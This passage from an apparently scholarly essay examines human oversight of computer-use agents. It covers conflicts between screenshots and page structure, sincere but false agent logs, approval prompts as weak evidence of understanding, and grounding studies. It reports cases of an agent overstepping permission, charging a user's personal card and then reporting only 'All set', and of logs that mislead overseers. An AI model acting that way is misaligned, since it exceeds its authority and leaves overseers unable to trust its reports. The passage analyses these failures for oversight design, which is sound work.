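| Pixel-priority prompt | 95–100% | 92–97% | 63–95% | 0 |
| Certificate check | 96–100% | 22–38% | 0% | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 56–75% | 28–43% | 3–7% | 1.8–2.0 |

The prompt had almost no effect here, although a similar instruction had nearly closed GPT-5.4's gap. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent must act by giving a number from the list, so even if it relies on the screenshot, it still has to find that number in the corrupted text. This is plausible, but the successful test used GPT-5.4 and the failed one used the four open models, so differences between the models may also have contributed.

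The certificate check prevents most wrong clicks by stopping the agent from acting, which it did in 59% to 77% of conflicts. The agent does less harm but completes no more tasks. Only the consistency gate reduced both wrong clicks and failures, but more than half of the conflicted actions still failed. On the denser Android screens, the gate needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries per action, and 68% to 94% of the actions were still wrong.

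*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against changes in the interface between observation and action. Immediately before each input, it checks that the target element is still the same, or that the windows are still arranged as they were in the last screenshot. If the check fails, the system blocks the input and either sends the model fresh evidence or prompts it to look again. This would stop a click from landing on a dialog that has just opened, but the system does not compare an element's label with the text on the screen.

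### Sincere reports that don't match the screen

When the screen and the page structure disagree, an agent can write a false log entry without making anything up or hiding anything, though overseers often take a false entry as a sign of one or the other. After buying the train ticket, for example, the agent might write "The price was £48, so I bought it." The report is sincere in the limited sense that it matches the information the agent acted on. An overseer who sees £55 on the screen will conclude that the report is false, but she won't notice anything wrong if she reads only the log.

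*Position* (2026), a paper on agents for disabled users, uses the term "silent failures" for cases in which an agent acts on incorrect information without revealing its uncertainty or its source. Questioning the agent may not help, because it can answer every question consistently from the same outdated page structure. (An overseer who uses a screen reader may be working from that structure too, and would then find the report correct.)

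However, an agent may be able to identify the source of its evidence. Zhang and colleagues had each model state whether its evidence came from the pixels, the structure, both or neither with certainty. When GPT-5.4 followed the structure, it never gave the pixels alone as its evidence. In a test with 120 conflicts, it also clicked the wrong element more often when its stated answer followed the structure (65% of cases) than when the answer followed the screen (26%). In the remaining cases it reported that it couldn't find the target. A log entry such as "£48, from page data" would therefore give the overseer a reason to check the screen, at least if the model reports its source this reliably.

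### Agents that read only screenshots

One reply is that developers should give the agent only what the overseer can see. They already can, since OpenAI offers one set of tools that works through screenshots and another that reads a page's text and controls, and Anthropic divides its tools similarly. *OS-Omni* makes screenshots the standard input for its benchmark to match human perception, and keeps page structure for debugging and comparison tests.

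An agent that works only from screenshots can't copy a stale value from the page structure or act on a listed element that isn't there. The overseer can also check the agent's account against the same image the agent used, whereas few people could check it against a tree of several thousand entries.

Answering in screen coordinates keeps a model from following conflicting page structure only if its input is purely visual. UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B, two specialised models that answer this way, followed the conflicting structure in only 2% to 7% of Zhang and colleagues' tests. But when Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered in coordinates and still received an element list, in 84% of cases it acted on a listed element that was not on the screen. Answering in coordinates also made that model less accurate when there was no conflict.

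Even when its input is purely visual, the agent sees a series of stills, while the overseer sees a continuous picture. Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, put the usual interval between stills at three to five seconds. They built 100 browser tasks that depend on changing or spoken content, such as counting the reviews in a rotating display that contain the word "excellent". Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38% of them with one screenshot per step, and 82% with a system that also supplied frames from between the steps, transcribed the speech, and kept the model's notes on what it had seen.

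Better vision explains only part of that improvement. In a control test, 19 of the 44 percentage points came from the format in which the system presented information to the model. The most useful part of that format was a list of elements from the DOM, so the fix for a weakness of screenshots relied partly on page structure.

Su and colleagues kept the input purely visual. They added a small model that watches the screen continuously, interrupts the agent's reasoning when something important changes, and cancels an action if its target has disappeared. On 49 tasks from the same collection, this raised a large model's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%. On ordinary desktop tasks, it saved time but made little difference to the success rate. An agent's timing can be improved, but the agent is still far from seeing what a person watching the whole time would see.

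The overseer and the model may also see the screen at different resolutions. In an example from Anthropic's advice, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display shrinks to about five pixels when the developer reduces the screenshot to 1,280 by 720. The model may then miss a tick that the overseer can see. Claude can now request an enlarged view of part of the screen, and newer models accept larger images. However, Anthropic notes that Claude may need a prompt about a specific region before it zooms in.

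A model can also receive a clear image and make poor use of it. In one condition of Zhang and colleagues' tests with missing phone elements, the four open models had only the screenshot, so no structure could mislead them, yet they correctly reported that the element was absent in only 45% to 77% of cases. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark built on behavioural experiments, reports that removing the screenshots reduced agents' scores by 43% on a task that required looking at pictures, but also by 49% on a task whose content was fully available as text. The agents evidently needed the screenshots, perhaps more to navigate the page than to read its content. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent noticed something because it was in the screenshot.

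Some control states are hard to see or hidden. *See, Think, Act* (2025) reports that agents have difficulty recognising from the image whether a switch is on or off, though this may be explicit in the page structure. If the agent misreads a switch for monthly donations, it may turn the donations on while trying to turn them off. The overseer can't see hidden form fields either, so she and the agent may share a false impression of what a click will do.

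So screenshot-only input removes the errors that Zhang and colleagues measured and makes the agent's evidence easier to inspect. It also removes a second source that could have helped catch some of the agent's other errors. That trade-off may be worth it for a simple purchase on a stable page. On pages with small controls, brief messages or hard-to-see settings, it would be better for the agent to use both sources and stop when they disagree. It could then show the overseer that the figure is £55 on the screen and £48 in the page data, and let her decide.

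People would take such a prompt seriously only if it were rare. The certificate check, the closest tested equivalent, also refused valid actions when the sources agreed, which raised the error rate in those cases to 6–10% on the web tasks and as much as 48% on Android.

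## Common ground and what counts as evidence of understanding

Suppose the agent stops when its sources disagree and shows the user a prompt saying that the train ticket costs £55 on the screen and £48 in the page data. She presses "Approve". She may have decided that £55 is acceptable, assumed that £48 was the real price, or just wanted to close the prompt. The agent receives the same signal in each case, so it would need other evidence that she had understood.

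Research on conversation has a detailed answer for two people, which starts from common ground.

### Shared knowledge and common ground

Two parties can know the same fact without it being common ground. Suppose the agent reads the new, higher price of £55 and the user sees it on her own screen, but neither can tell that the other has noticed. If she types "go ahead", the agent doesn't know whether she has accepted the increase or missed it. Barr and Keysar (2004) insist on this distinction in *Is language processing different in dialogue?* Shared knowledge is what two people both know, while common ground requires them also to know that they share it.

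That requirement seems to go on for ever. If it is common ground between two people that Paris is the capital of France, each must know it, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that she knows it, and so on. David Lewis avoided the endless list in *Convention* (1969) by starting from a public state of affairs. In his definition, a proposition *p* is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs *A* holds such that:

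- everyone in the group has reason to believe that *A* holds
- *A* indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that *A* holds
- *A* indicates to everyone that *p*

An announcement on a station platform is a good example of *A*. The passengers hear that the train is cancelled, and they can tell that everyone else on the platform heard it too. An approval prompt in the middle of a user's screen might also qualify. Lewis's conditions concern what people have *reason* to believe, which can differ from what they do believe, so a prompt could meet the definition even if the user clicked without reading it.

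In his 1978 account, Robert Stalnaker describes a speaker's presuppositions as the propositions "whose truth he takes for granted as part of the background" (quoted in Catchpole, 2006, *Interaction in dialogue*). The speaker treats these propositions as common ground, but can be wrong. An agent that writes "I'll use your saved card" presupposes that there is one saved card and that the user knows which. If she has two, she and the agent may continue for some time with different assumptions about the card.

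*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes common ground as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people have to update from moment to moment as they talk. Its three main sources are shared surroundings, the conversation so far and membership of the same community, which *Discourse and Dialogue* (Brennan, Kuhlen and Charoy) illustrates with a cup. "Give me the cup" works if there is only one on the table between the speakers. "Where did you get it?" works because they have just mentioned the cup, and "at the pottery sale on campus" works because both belong to the same campus. A language model can usually rely on the conversation so far and on what the user's community knows, such as what goes on a Hawaiian pizza. Shared surroundings are less reliable, since the agent and the overseer may be looking at different representations of them.

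### How a contribution works

In an exchange that Clark and Brennan analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the word "car". She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". According to Clark and Brennan, Alan has asked his question only once he and Barbara have established that she understood it, not as soon as he utters it.

A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, A presents an utterance *u* to B, assuming that if B gives evidence *e* or stronger, A can believe that B understands what he means. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence *e* that she believes she understands, assuming that A will then believe it too. Alan's question was the presentation. The acceptance included Barbara's query and his "yeah", and ended only when she began her answer.

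By the end of the presentation, B may believe she is in one of four states. The right-hand column shows each state for an invented prompt, "Pay £55 to RailFast?"

| State | The listener | The overseer at the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Didn't notice that A said anything | Is typing in another window when the prompt appears, and her Enter key answers it |
| 1 | Noticed that A said something | Sees that a box has appeared |
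| 2 | Heard the words correctly | Reads the name and the amount |
| 3 | Understood what A meant | Realises that RailFast is a reseller and that £55 includes its fee |

An approval can come from someone in any of the four states. Barbara was in state 3 for most of Alan's question but only in state 2 for the end of it. She wanted to be in state 3 for the whole question, so she spoke up.

People cannot understand each other perfectly, so they aim for a standard that Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. The speaker and the listener must mutually believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Gossip requires less understanding than a telephone number, where every digit matters. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. Two people may also set different criteria. A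 father teaching his five-year-old a game may keep checking long after the child thinks he has understood. The same could happen when a bank wants a customer to understand where her money is going and she wants to finish quickly.

### Positive evidence

Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, and that this evidence commonly takes one of three forms. They say many accounts of language, including Stalnaker's, assume that speakers look only for signs of trouble and otherwise take themselves to have been clear. They object that people who relied on this assumption would often accept things with little justification.

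Acknowledgements such as "uh huh", "yeah" and nods signal that the listener is passing up a chance to ask for a repair. A relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question, is stronger evidence of understanding. The most basic form of evidence is continued attention. A speaker who sees the listener look puzzled or turn to someone else will usually stop and try to fix the problem.

If every acknowledgment, such as "uh huh", had to be acknowledged in turn, no conversation would end. A relevant next turn prevents this because it shows that the listener understood and also moves the conversation on.

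A wrong next turn is just as useful, because it exposes a misunderstanding at once. Clark and Brennan borrow an example from the Marx Brothers, in which Groucho tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr Jones, and Chico asks where.

People use different techniques to confirm understanding of different kinds of content. A listener can confirm which object the speaker means by describing it differently or pointing at it. A speaker can present a long instruction in instalments and wait for a response after each. For instance, an expert explaining how to assemble a pump made sure that the novice had found the right spout before explaining where to put it. An editable plan, like the one that Magentic-UI shows before it starts work, uses the first technique. It puts the user's request in different words, which is better evidence of understanding than "Sure, I'll do that."

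According to the principle of least collaborative effort, which Clark and Brennan take from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), people try to minimise the combined work of speaker and listener between the start of a contribution and its acceptance. This explains why speakers often say something incomplete and let the listener help. In one recorded conversation, a speaker says "That tree has, uh, uh", the listener supplies "tentworms", and they carry on sooner than if the speaker had found the word alone.

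### Prompts, live views and traces as media

The available techniques depend on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties a medium may have, and their definitions also fit the displays overseers use.

| Property | Approval prompt | Live view | Trace read afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: both share the same surroundings | No | Partly, as both have the same browser but may receive different representations | No |
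| Visibility: each can see the other | No | No, as the agent can't see the overseer | No |
| Audibility: they communicate by speaking | No | No | No |
| Cotemporality: one receives roughly when the other produces | Yes, if she is at the screen | Yes | No |
| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | No, the agent waits | Partly, as she can take over the mouse | No |
| Sequentiality: turns stay in order | Yes, unless prompts pile up | Partly, as a correction may arrive one click late | No |
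| Reviewability: the receiver can look back | Until she answers | No | Yes |
| Revisability: the sender can revise before sending | Yes | No | Yes |

Face-to-face conversation has the first six properties, while letters have only the last two. A trace is much like a letter in that it keeps a good record, but by the time the reader finds something unclear, the writer is doing something else. An overseer can fill some of the gaps by using more than one of the three displays.

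The approval prompt scores fairly well on Clark and Brennan's list of properties of communication media, and resembles typed conversation between terminals. But the list doesn't include how much a reply can express, because both people can say or write what they like in all seven media they compare. At an approval prompt, the agent writes sentences, but the overseer can reply only by pressing one of two buttons.

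The framework still applies reasonably well to newer media. Fox Tree and Clark (2013), in *Communicative Effectiveness of Written versus Spoken Feedback*, compared video chat with instant messaging and also attributed the differences to the constraints each medium puts on grounding.

Each medium also has costs, of which Clark and Brennan describe eleven. The speaker bears those of formulating and producing an utterance, the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it, and both bear the rest, such as delay and repairing mistakes. Agents upset this balance because a model can write a 300-word justification in seconds, but a person needs more than a minute to read it. Almost all the collaborative effort then falls on the overseer, who may read a more thorough prompt less carefully. A mistake is easy to repair while the agent is waiting at a prompt. If someone finds it later in a trace,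 the agent may already have acted, and repairing it may mean getting a refund from a railway company.

### Does pressing "Approve" ground an action?

Clark and Brennan's model suggests a short argument against relying on approvals:

1. An action is grounded between an agent and an overseer only if there is positive evidence that she understood it well enough for current purposes.
2. An overseer can press "Approve" without understanding the action.
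3. So pressing "Approve" does not, by itself, ground the action.

The argument is invalid as it stands, because evidence doesn't have to be infallible. Clark and Brennan count nodding and saying "uh huh" as positive evidence of understanding, even though people can do both without understanding. The argument needs a stronger second premise, that an overseer who hasn't understood is nearly as likely to press "Approve" as one who has.

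Let *U* mean that she understood the prompt and *E* that she gave a certain response. By Bayes' theorem:

P(*U* | *E*) = P(*E* | *U*) P(*U*) ÷ [P(*E* | *U*) P(*U*) + P(*E* | not *U*) P(not *U*)]

Suppose a user understands half of her prompts and approves 95% of those she understands and 90% of those she doesn't. Her approval of a prompt raises the probability that she understood it from 50% to about 51%. Now suppose the prompt asks what price she is willing to pay and why, and she gives a sensible answer to 95% of the prompts she understands but only 10% of those she doesn't. A sensible answer raises the probability from 50% to about 90%.

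Approval is weak evidence of understanding when it comes from a user who approves nearly everything, and stronger evidence when it comes from one who regularly refuses bad actions. If a colleague has caught three wrong payments this month, her approval of the fourth request is real evidence that she understood it.

The first premise's demand for positive evidence applies to every action, but for some actions very little evidence is enough, because Clark and Brennan's criterion depends on the purpose. Adding a pizza to a cart, for example, is easy to undo, so an agent that carried on unless someone objected would do little harm.

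Approval may give an agent permission even if the user didn't understand what she approved. A lawyer might point out that a signature can bind someone who never read the contract, and pressing "Approve" may likewise make the user responsible. But if approval binds the user whether or not she understood, neither the agent nor its developer can later cite it as proof that she did.

The best argument for treating a click on "Approve" as evidence of understanding comes from the contribution model itself. "Pay £55 to RailFast?" is a question, and "Approve" is an answer to it. An answer is a relevant next turn, which Clark and Brennan consider excellent evidence. When Barbara finally said "no", that one word showed that she had understood Alan.

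However, Barbara could have said anything, and she had already repeated the part of the question that she was unsure of. A person's next turn is evidence of understanding because someone who had misunderstood would probably have said something else. When the only replies are two buttons, both fit the question, however badly the person has misread it. If Groucho had sent Chico an approval prompt about meeting Mr Jones, Chico would have pressed "Approve", and neither would have noticed the misunderstanding.

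A bare "yes" in conversation, like an overseer's approval of an agent's action, can be weak evidence of understanding, though people accept it all the time. But a spoken "yes" comes with a tone of voice, a pause or a glance, and the next few turns give the speaker more chances to notice a mistake. After an approval, the agent may make a payment in its very next turn, so the overseer may not get another chance to catch a mistake first.

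Pressing "Approve" is therefore best treated as an acknowledgement, which is enough for actions that are easy to reverse. For a large payment, the prompt should ask for something that a person who had misunderstood would be unlikely to supply, such as a choice between the two prices. Copying out the amount would only show that the user has reached state 2. Verbatim repetition works for telephone numbers because there is nothing to understand beyond the digits, but a user can type "£55" correctly without knowing that the ticket is non-refundable.

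Such questions take effort, and people who met one at every step would soon look for a way to turn them off.

### Addressees and overhearers

Many overseers read what the agent did without having taken part. In a 1989 experiment that Catchpole describes, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested how much taking part matters. They used tangrams, figures made of geometric pieces arranged to look vaguely like people or animals. One person described the figures to a second, the addressee, who tried to put a set of them in the right order. The two could talk freely. A third person listened and tried to arrange the same figures but could not speak.

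The overhearers heard the same words as the addressees but arranged the figures less accurately. Schober and Clark also let some overhearers stop and start a tape of the conversation as often as they liked, but this did not seem to help.

Schober and Clark's explanation is that two people in conversation settle on the first way of seeing a figure that suits them both. If one suggests an ice skater or perhaps a chicken, and the other a ballerina or a hen, they will probably settle on a chicken or hen. An overhearer who can see the figure only as an ice skater cannot tell them so. The speaker also moves on when the addressee is ready, even if the overhearer is not.

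Barr and Keysar, who reject much of Clark's theory, accept the result and explain it similarly, arguing that different people misunderstand different things, so listeners who can ask get answers to their own questions. In an earlier experiment of theirs, where listeners could not ask questions, those who thought they were overhearing matched the speaker's meaning as well as those who thought they were being addressed. Overhearers' disadvantage therefore seems to come from being unable to ask, not from processing language differently.

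Someone reading an agent's trace is much like the overhearer who had the tape. She can reread every step, but she couldn't ask what "the usual address" meant when the agent wrote it. If the result carries over from speech to text, better search and replay functions won't make up for being unable to ask at the time.

Still, the comparison doesn't fit every part of a trace. The agent addresses its final summary to the user, though she can reply only after the task is over. She is closer to an overhearer of the working notes and tool calls, which the agent produces to do the task. An auditor who examines a stranger's run overhears all of it, including the user's instructions.

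Joining late makes understanding harder because descriptions get shorter with use. In one of Catchpole's experiments, speakers used an average of 29.5 words the first time they described a tangram and 12.2 the eighth time. Human speakers adjust for newcomers. In an experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), speakers changed partners halfway through the task. They went back to longer descriptions if the new partner had only listened in as a bystander, but kept the short ones if the new partner had been part of the group. An agent that keeps using its own shorthand when an overseer joins at step 40 doesn't make this adjustment.

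In a 1999 experiment by Jean Fox Tree, overhearers picked out tangrams more accurately after listening to a dialogue than after a monologue, and Catchpole replicated the finding. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* attributes the benefit to hearing the figure described from more than one perspective. A trace in which one agent questions another might therefore be easier to follow than a single agent's report, though these experiments did not involve reading logs.

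### Two rival accounts of dialogue

In Clark's theory, people keep track of what their partners know. Boaz Keysar and his colleagues doubt that people do this by default. For *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000), Keysar, Barr and colleagues recorded the eye movements of listeners who were following a speaker's instructions to move objects, some of which the speaker could not see. The listeners still looked at the objects hidden from the speaker as possible referents, and had to use what they knew about the speaker's view to correct themselves. On this account, people first interpret words from their own point of view, then use common ground to correct mistakes.

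The evidence is contested. Rubio Fernandez (2017) notes that adults made almost no errors in the 1960s task that Keysar's version derives from, and finds it ironic that the task has since become a test of miscommunication. Later experiments by other researchers suggest that listeners use the speaker's perspective from early on, along with other cues.

Egocentric interpretation takes little effort and usually works when both parties see the same thing, but it fails in the situations the previous section described. An overseer who reads "I chose the cheapest ticket" will look for the cheapest ticket on *her* screen. If Keysar is even partly right, telling her once that the agent reads page structure won't be enough, because she would have to remember it at every line she reads.

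The same bias affects the instructions people write. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported on an experiment by Keysar and Anne Henly in which speakers systematically overestimated how well they had conveyed their meaning, even when they knew their words were ambiguous. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not show this bias. A user is therefore a poor judge of whether her own request was clear.

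Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed another rival model in 2004. In it, partners in a dialogue align mostly through priming, the automatic tendency to reuse words and sentence structures they have just heard. Using similar words leads them to similar ideas of the situation. Neither person has to reason about what the other knows, though people do so when they have the resources.

The effect extends to machines. Catchpole cites experiments in which people copied a partner's sentence structures more when they believed the partner was a computer, and copied its words more when the computer looked old-fashioned. Barr and Keysar find the model appealing but object to calling its result "implicit common ground" because they consider it only shared knowledge.

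Consistent wording helps an overseer, who has less to work out if the plan, the prompt and the log all call the item "Hawaiian pizza". But matching words are weak evidence that an agent has understood a request, because language models readily reuse the request's wording.

The three accounts disagree about how much ordinary conversation depends on modelling one's partner. They agree that asking questions and making corrections both help, so the case against relying on a bare approval does not depend on which account is right.

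### Can an agent share a mutual belief?

The grounding criterion requires both parties to *believe* that the listener has understood, and it is unclear whether an AI agent believes anything. Oversight can proceed without resolving this because, in the contribution model, mutual belief determines whether a speaker carries on, rephrases or asks a question. An internal state that determined the same choices would be a functional substitute for belief.

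For the train ticket, the agent would need to keep a record of what the user had seen and what she had shown she understood, and act on it. If the price rose to £61 after she approved £55, the agent would ask again, because her approval didn't cover the higher price. If she had only pressed a button, the agent would record that it had mentioned the non-refundable fare but had not yet established that she understood it.

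The user also needs a correct view of the record, or the result is one-sided. Substitutes are most likely to fail here. In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) imagine a user who concludes after a few successful bookings that the agent will remember her preferences, although it can't reliably do so. A colleague might notice from her remarks that she was assuming too much. With an agent, it would be safer to show her a list of what it has stored and state plainly what it will forget.

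A record that both the user and the agent can inspect is a fair candidate for common ground under Lewis's definition, which depends on what a public state of affairs gives each party reason to believe. If common ground requires conscious belief, the record may be only bookkeeping. It is still good enough for approving and correcting actions if it tracks the evidence and the user can check it.

### Whether agents ask

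None of this helps if the agent never checks. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2024) compared language models' replies with people's at the same points in recorded dialogues. The models asked fewer clarifying questions, made fewer other attempts at grounding, and often presumed common ground. Training on human preferences reduced such attempts further, perhaps because people prefer an answer that looks complete to a question. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, a 2025 follow-up based largely on logs of real conversations, found that models started a clarification about a third as often as people did. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and they examined conversation, where a wrong guess matters less than it does in a shop.

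In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton try to make this kind of checking part of how developers think about alignment, which usually refers to training a model to act as people intend. They argue that alignment also has to continue while people use an agent. The name stands for specification, process, evaluation, adaptation and recalibration. The first three come from earlier work by Michael Terry and colleagues, and the other two cover changes over time. *SPEAR* is a position paper with no experiments, but it follows one example, a flight from New York to a conference near Washington, through all five.

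Specification concerns how the user and the agent reach a shared understanding of the task. Long and Chilton borrow Clark and Brennan's distinction between acknowledging a request and giving evidence of having understood it. For example, a user asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight. The agent asks whether she would accept a flight from LaGuardia to Washington's National airport for under $400, departing between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. She replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. Her answer is good evidence because she couldn't have given it without understanding the question. A bare "yes" would have been much less informative, because the question contains at least four assumptions and she might have considered only the price.

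Process covers when the agent should act, ask, defer or pause. In the example, the company's payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's personal card and reports "Your flight is booked. All set." The agent treats permission to book as permission to choose how to pay. Under the earlier definition, the personal card is in *A(d)* but perhaps not in *O(d)*. The agent could have settled this by asking the user one question.

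In discussing evaluation, the paper recommends reports that a user can compare with what she wanted. "Your flight is confirmed" is only an acknowledgement. A better report would give the price, $350, say that the flight arrives half an hour after her deadline, and offer a way to find an earlier one.

Adaptation is about what the agent carries forward. If it saves the $100 rule and she keeps accepting the results, an answer about one trip becomes a policy for every trip. Long and Chilton would have the agent ask whether to keep the rule.

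Recalibration covers the user's own habits. After several good bookings, the user in the example stops reading the full itinerary and checks only the summary. Her approvals look the same as before, but they are now weaker evidence that she knows what she has approved.

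## Reaching agreement when partners perceive differently

If people work together by showing as well as telling, hiding one person's work from the other should make the task harder. Clark and Krych (2004) measured this effect in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*. A director told a builder how to assemble loose Lego blocks into a copy of a finished model that only the director could see.

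### Seeing a partner's work

Twenty-eight pairs built ten models each. For half the pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's hands and blocks from the director. These pairs took 194 seconds and 450 words per model, compared with 90 seconds and 213 words for pairs without the barrier. Hiding the partners' faces made no measurable difference.

The barrier hardly affected accuracy. Pairs got 5 of 140 models wrong without it and 7 of 140 with it, so those who couldn't see compensated by talking. On one model that the researchers timed closely, checking that blocks were in the right place took 5% of the time when the director could see them and 21% when she couldn't.

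Ten other directors recorded their instructions with no builder present. The builders who later used the recordings could stop and rewind them, but they got 39% of the models wrong. The worst set of instructions produced ten wrong models out of ten. When the researchers gave it to a second builder, nine were wrong, so the instructions seem to have been mostly at fault. A user who types a long request and then leaves the agent to work alone is in much the same position as those directors.

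When the blocks were visible, builders asked many of their questions without speaking. They held up a block to ask whether it was the right one, or "poised" it, in Clark and Krych's term, just above the model to ask whether it went there. In the 16 video clips that Clark and Krych analysed in detail, two-thirds of the builders' 332 recorded actions were gestures of this sort, and directors responded to all but five of them. One builder tried four positions in about four seconds, and the director rejected the first three and accepted the last.

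Directors usually replied within a second, and a longer silence suggested that the position was wrong. When someone watches an agent through a live view, silence works as approval, because the agent carries on unless she interrupts. An agent could imitate poising a block by highlighting the "Pay" button and waiting. But unlike a block held over a model, which shows what the model will look like, a highlighted button doesn't show what the payment will include.

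Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, moved a similar task onto computers. In each of 12 pairs, a helper told a worker how to arrange four coloured pieces on a screen. The helper saw the worker's arrangement immediately, after a three-second delay, or not at all. Pairs took an average of 52.3 seconds per puzzle with the immediate view, 69.6 with the delayed view and 76.7 with no view. Gergle and colleagues conclude that the delay eliminated the benefit of the shared view, although pairs were still seven seconds faster on average with the delayed view than with none. The immediate view helped most when the pieces kept changing colour and a description such as "the red one" could soon be out of date.

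Workers were also more likely to say they had understood when the helper couldn't see their moves. Their own view was the same throughout, so they must have adjusted to what the helper could see. This counts against a purely egocentric account of conversation, though the researchers had told both partners before each trial what the helper would see.

Gergle and colleagues considered three seconds unrealistically long for many technologies of the time, but it is at the short end of the interval that Li and Shi give for agents' screenshots. However, the experiment tested only cases where the person giving instructions had the outdated view, whereas in computer use the agent more often has it.

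### A robot that couldn't recognise the objects

Both partners in these experiments could recognise a red block, so a shared view was enough. *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai, She and colleagues, 2014) studied partners who looked at the same table but perceived different things on it.

The researchers asked 24 people to teach names to NAO, a small humanoid robot. A table held ten everyday objects, six of which had secret names that only the person knew, such as "Bill" for a green cup. Each person did the task four times with different objects. The researchers made 10% or 30% of the objects unrecognisable to the robot in the "low-mismatch" condition, and 60% or 90% in the "high-mismatch" condition.

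In half of the dialogues, the robot only accepted or rejected what the person told it, with replies such as "Got it" or "I don't see it". In the other half, it also described what it perceived, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric". It pointed at the object in both kinds of dialogue, but on a crowded table the pointing was sometimes too imprecise to help. The task ended when the person believed the robot had learned all six names, or when the robot had learned nothing new for three minutes.

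This design separates perceived common ground, the belief that both parties understand the same thing, from true common ground, which means they actually do. It measures perceived common ground by the person's belief that the task was complete, and true common ground by the number of names the robot had attached to the right objects.

| Mismatch | Robot's replies | Person believed the task was complete | Average correct names in those dialogues, out of six |
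|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept or reject only | 17 of 24 (71%) | 3.47 |
| Low | With a description | 6 of 24 (25%) | 3.67 |
| High | Accept or reject only | 14 of 24 (58%) | 2.36 |
| High | With a description | 6 of 24 (25%) | 3.67 |

When the robot gave no description, people were far more likely to believe they had succeeded. Under high mismatch, those people had conveyed fewer than half of the names. Even in the best condition, they were wrong about more than two names in six, so a description made false confidence less common, but the confidence that remained was still unreliable.

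The statistical support is uneven. The four rates of belief differed significantly overall (p = 0.001), and the effect of adding a description was significant under low mismatch but marginal under high mismatch. For correct names, the overall effect of adding a description was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.083), and the contrast between 2.36 and 3.67 is based on 14 and 6 dialogues, respectively. The reported test of belief also matches a calculation that treats all 96 dialogues as independent, although each person contributed four.

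The 25% figures have another problem. The remaining dialogues ended because the robot had stopped learning, not because a person had correctly concluded that it had misunderstood. Its descriptions may have exposed mistakes and kept people trying, as Chai and colleagues suggest. But they also gave people more objects to refer back to as "it", and the robot's language software was worse at following such references. Under high mismatch, its accuracy at tracking which object was under discussion fell from 74.2% to 60.5%. Some tasks may have failed simply because the robot lost track of the object.

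A second round helps separate these explanations. The same people repeated the 53 failed tasks while a researcher corrected the robot's interpretation of their language. This time 28 dialogues ended with the person believing the task was complete. Under high mismatch, the robot had an average of 4.50 names right when it described what it perceived and 3.25 when it didn't. Under low mismatch, the averages were 4.36 and 4.75. The interaction between mismatch and description was significant (p = 0.010), which makes it the study's best evidence that descriptions help when perceptions differ greatly. But the sample was small, and everyone in it had already tried the same task once.

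In the train ticket example, if the agent replied "I'll buy the ticket at £48", the user would have a chance to object that her screen shows £55, whereas "Got it" would give her no reason to suspect anything.

### Matching words to perceived objects

A robot that mistakes a can for a box may still work out which object a person means, because people usually mention more than an object's type. *Towards Mediating Shared Perceptual Basis in Situated Dialogue* (Liu, Fang and Chai, 2012) describes a method that compares two graphs, or networks of points and links. In the discourse graph, each point is an object someone has mentioned, with properties such as "blue", and each link is a relation such as "to the right of". The vision graph records the objects the robot has detected, with their measured colours and positions. A program searches for the pairing of points between the two graphs that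 fits best overall, even if some details conflict.

Liu and Chai (2015), in *Learning to Mediate Perceptual Differences in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, give each possible pairing a score:

score = sum over objects of the average of (*α* × *f*) + sum over relations of the average of (*β* × *f*)

Here *f* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a word fits what the robot perceives. The weights *α* and *β* also run from 0 to 1 and represent how much the robot should trust each kind of property or relation.

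Suppose a table holds a green cup, with a blue can to its right and a red apple to its left. The robot recognises the cup but takes the can for a box and the apple for a can. Someone asks for "the blue can to the right of the green cup". The can is in shadow, so its colour fits "blue" only moderately well. The values of *f* in this invented example are:

| Object | Fit with "can" | Fit with "blue" | Fit with "to the right of the cup" |
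|---|---|---|---|
| The can, which the robot takes for a box | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The apple, which the robot takes for a can | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With every weight at 1, the properties alone give the can (0.1 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.35 and the apple (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.50, so the robot would choose the apple. Adding the relation raises the can to 1.25 and the apple to 0.60, which corrects the recognition error and makes the can the robot's choice. (The cup adds the same amount to both totals.)

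If the person had asked only for "the blue can", the weights could have had the same effect. Suppose the robot has learned weights of 0.45 for type and 0.90 for colour. The can now scores (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.29, and the apple scores (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.25, so the robot narrowly picks the can.

Liu and colleagues tested their method, which used costs in place of scores, on dialogues between three pairs of people. One partner saw an ordinary picture of some objects. The other saw a crude version that showed only what simple vision software had recognised. The software had misidentified 150 of the 177 objects to be named. For those 150, the method found the right object 38.7% of the time using properties alone and 66% when it also used relations. The researchers had annotated the meaning of each sentence by hand, so the method would probably do worse on speech without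 such annotations.

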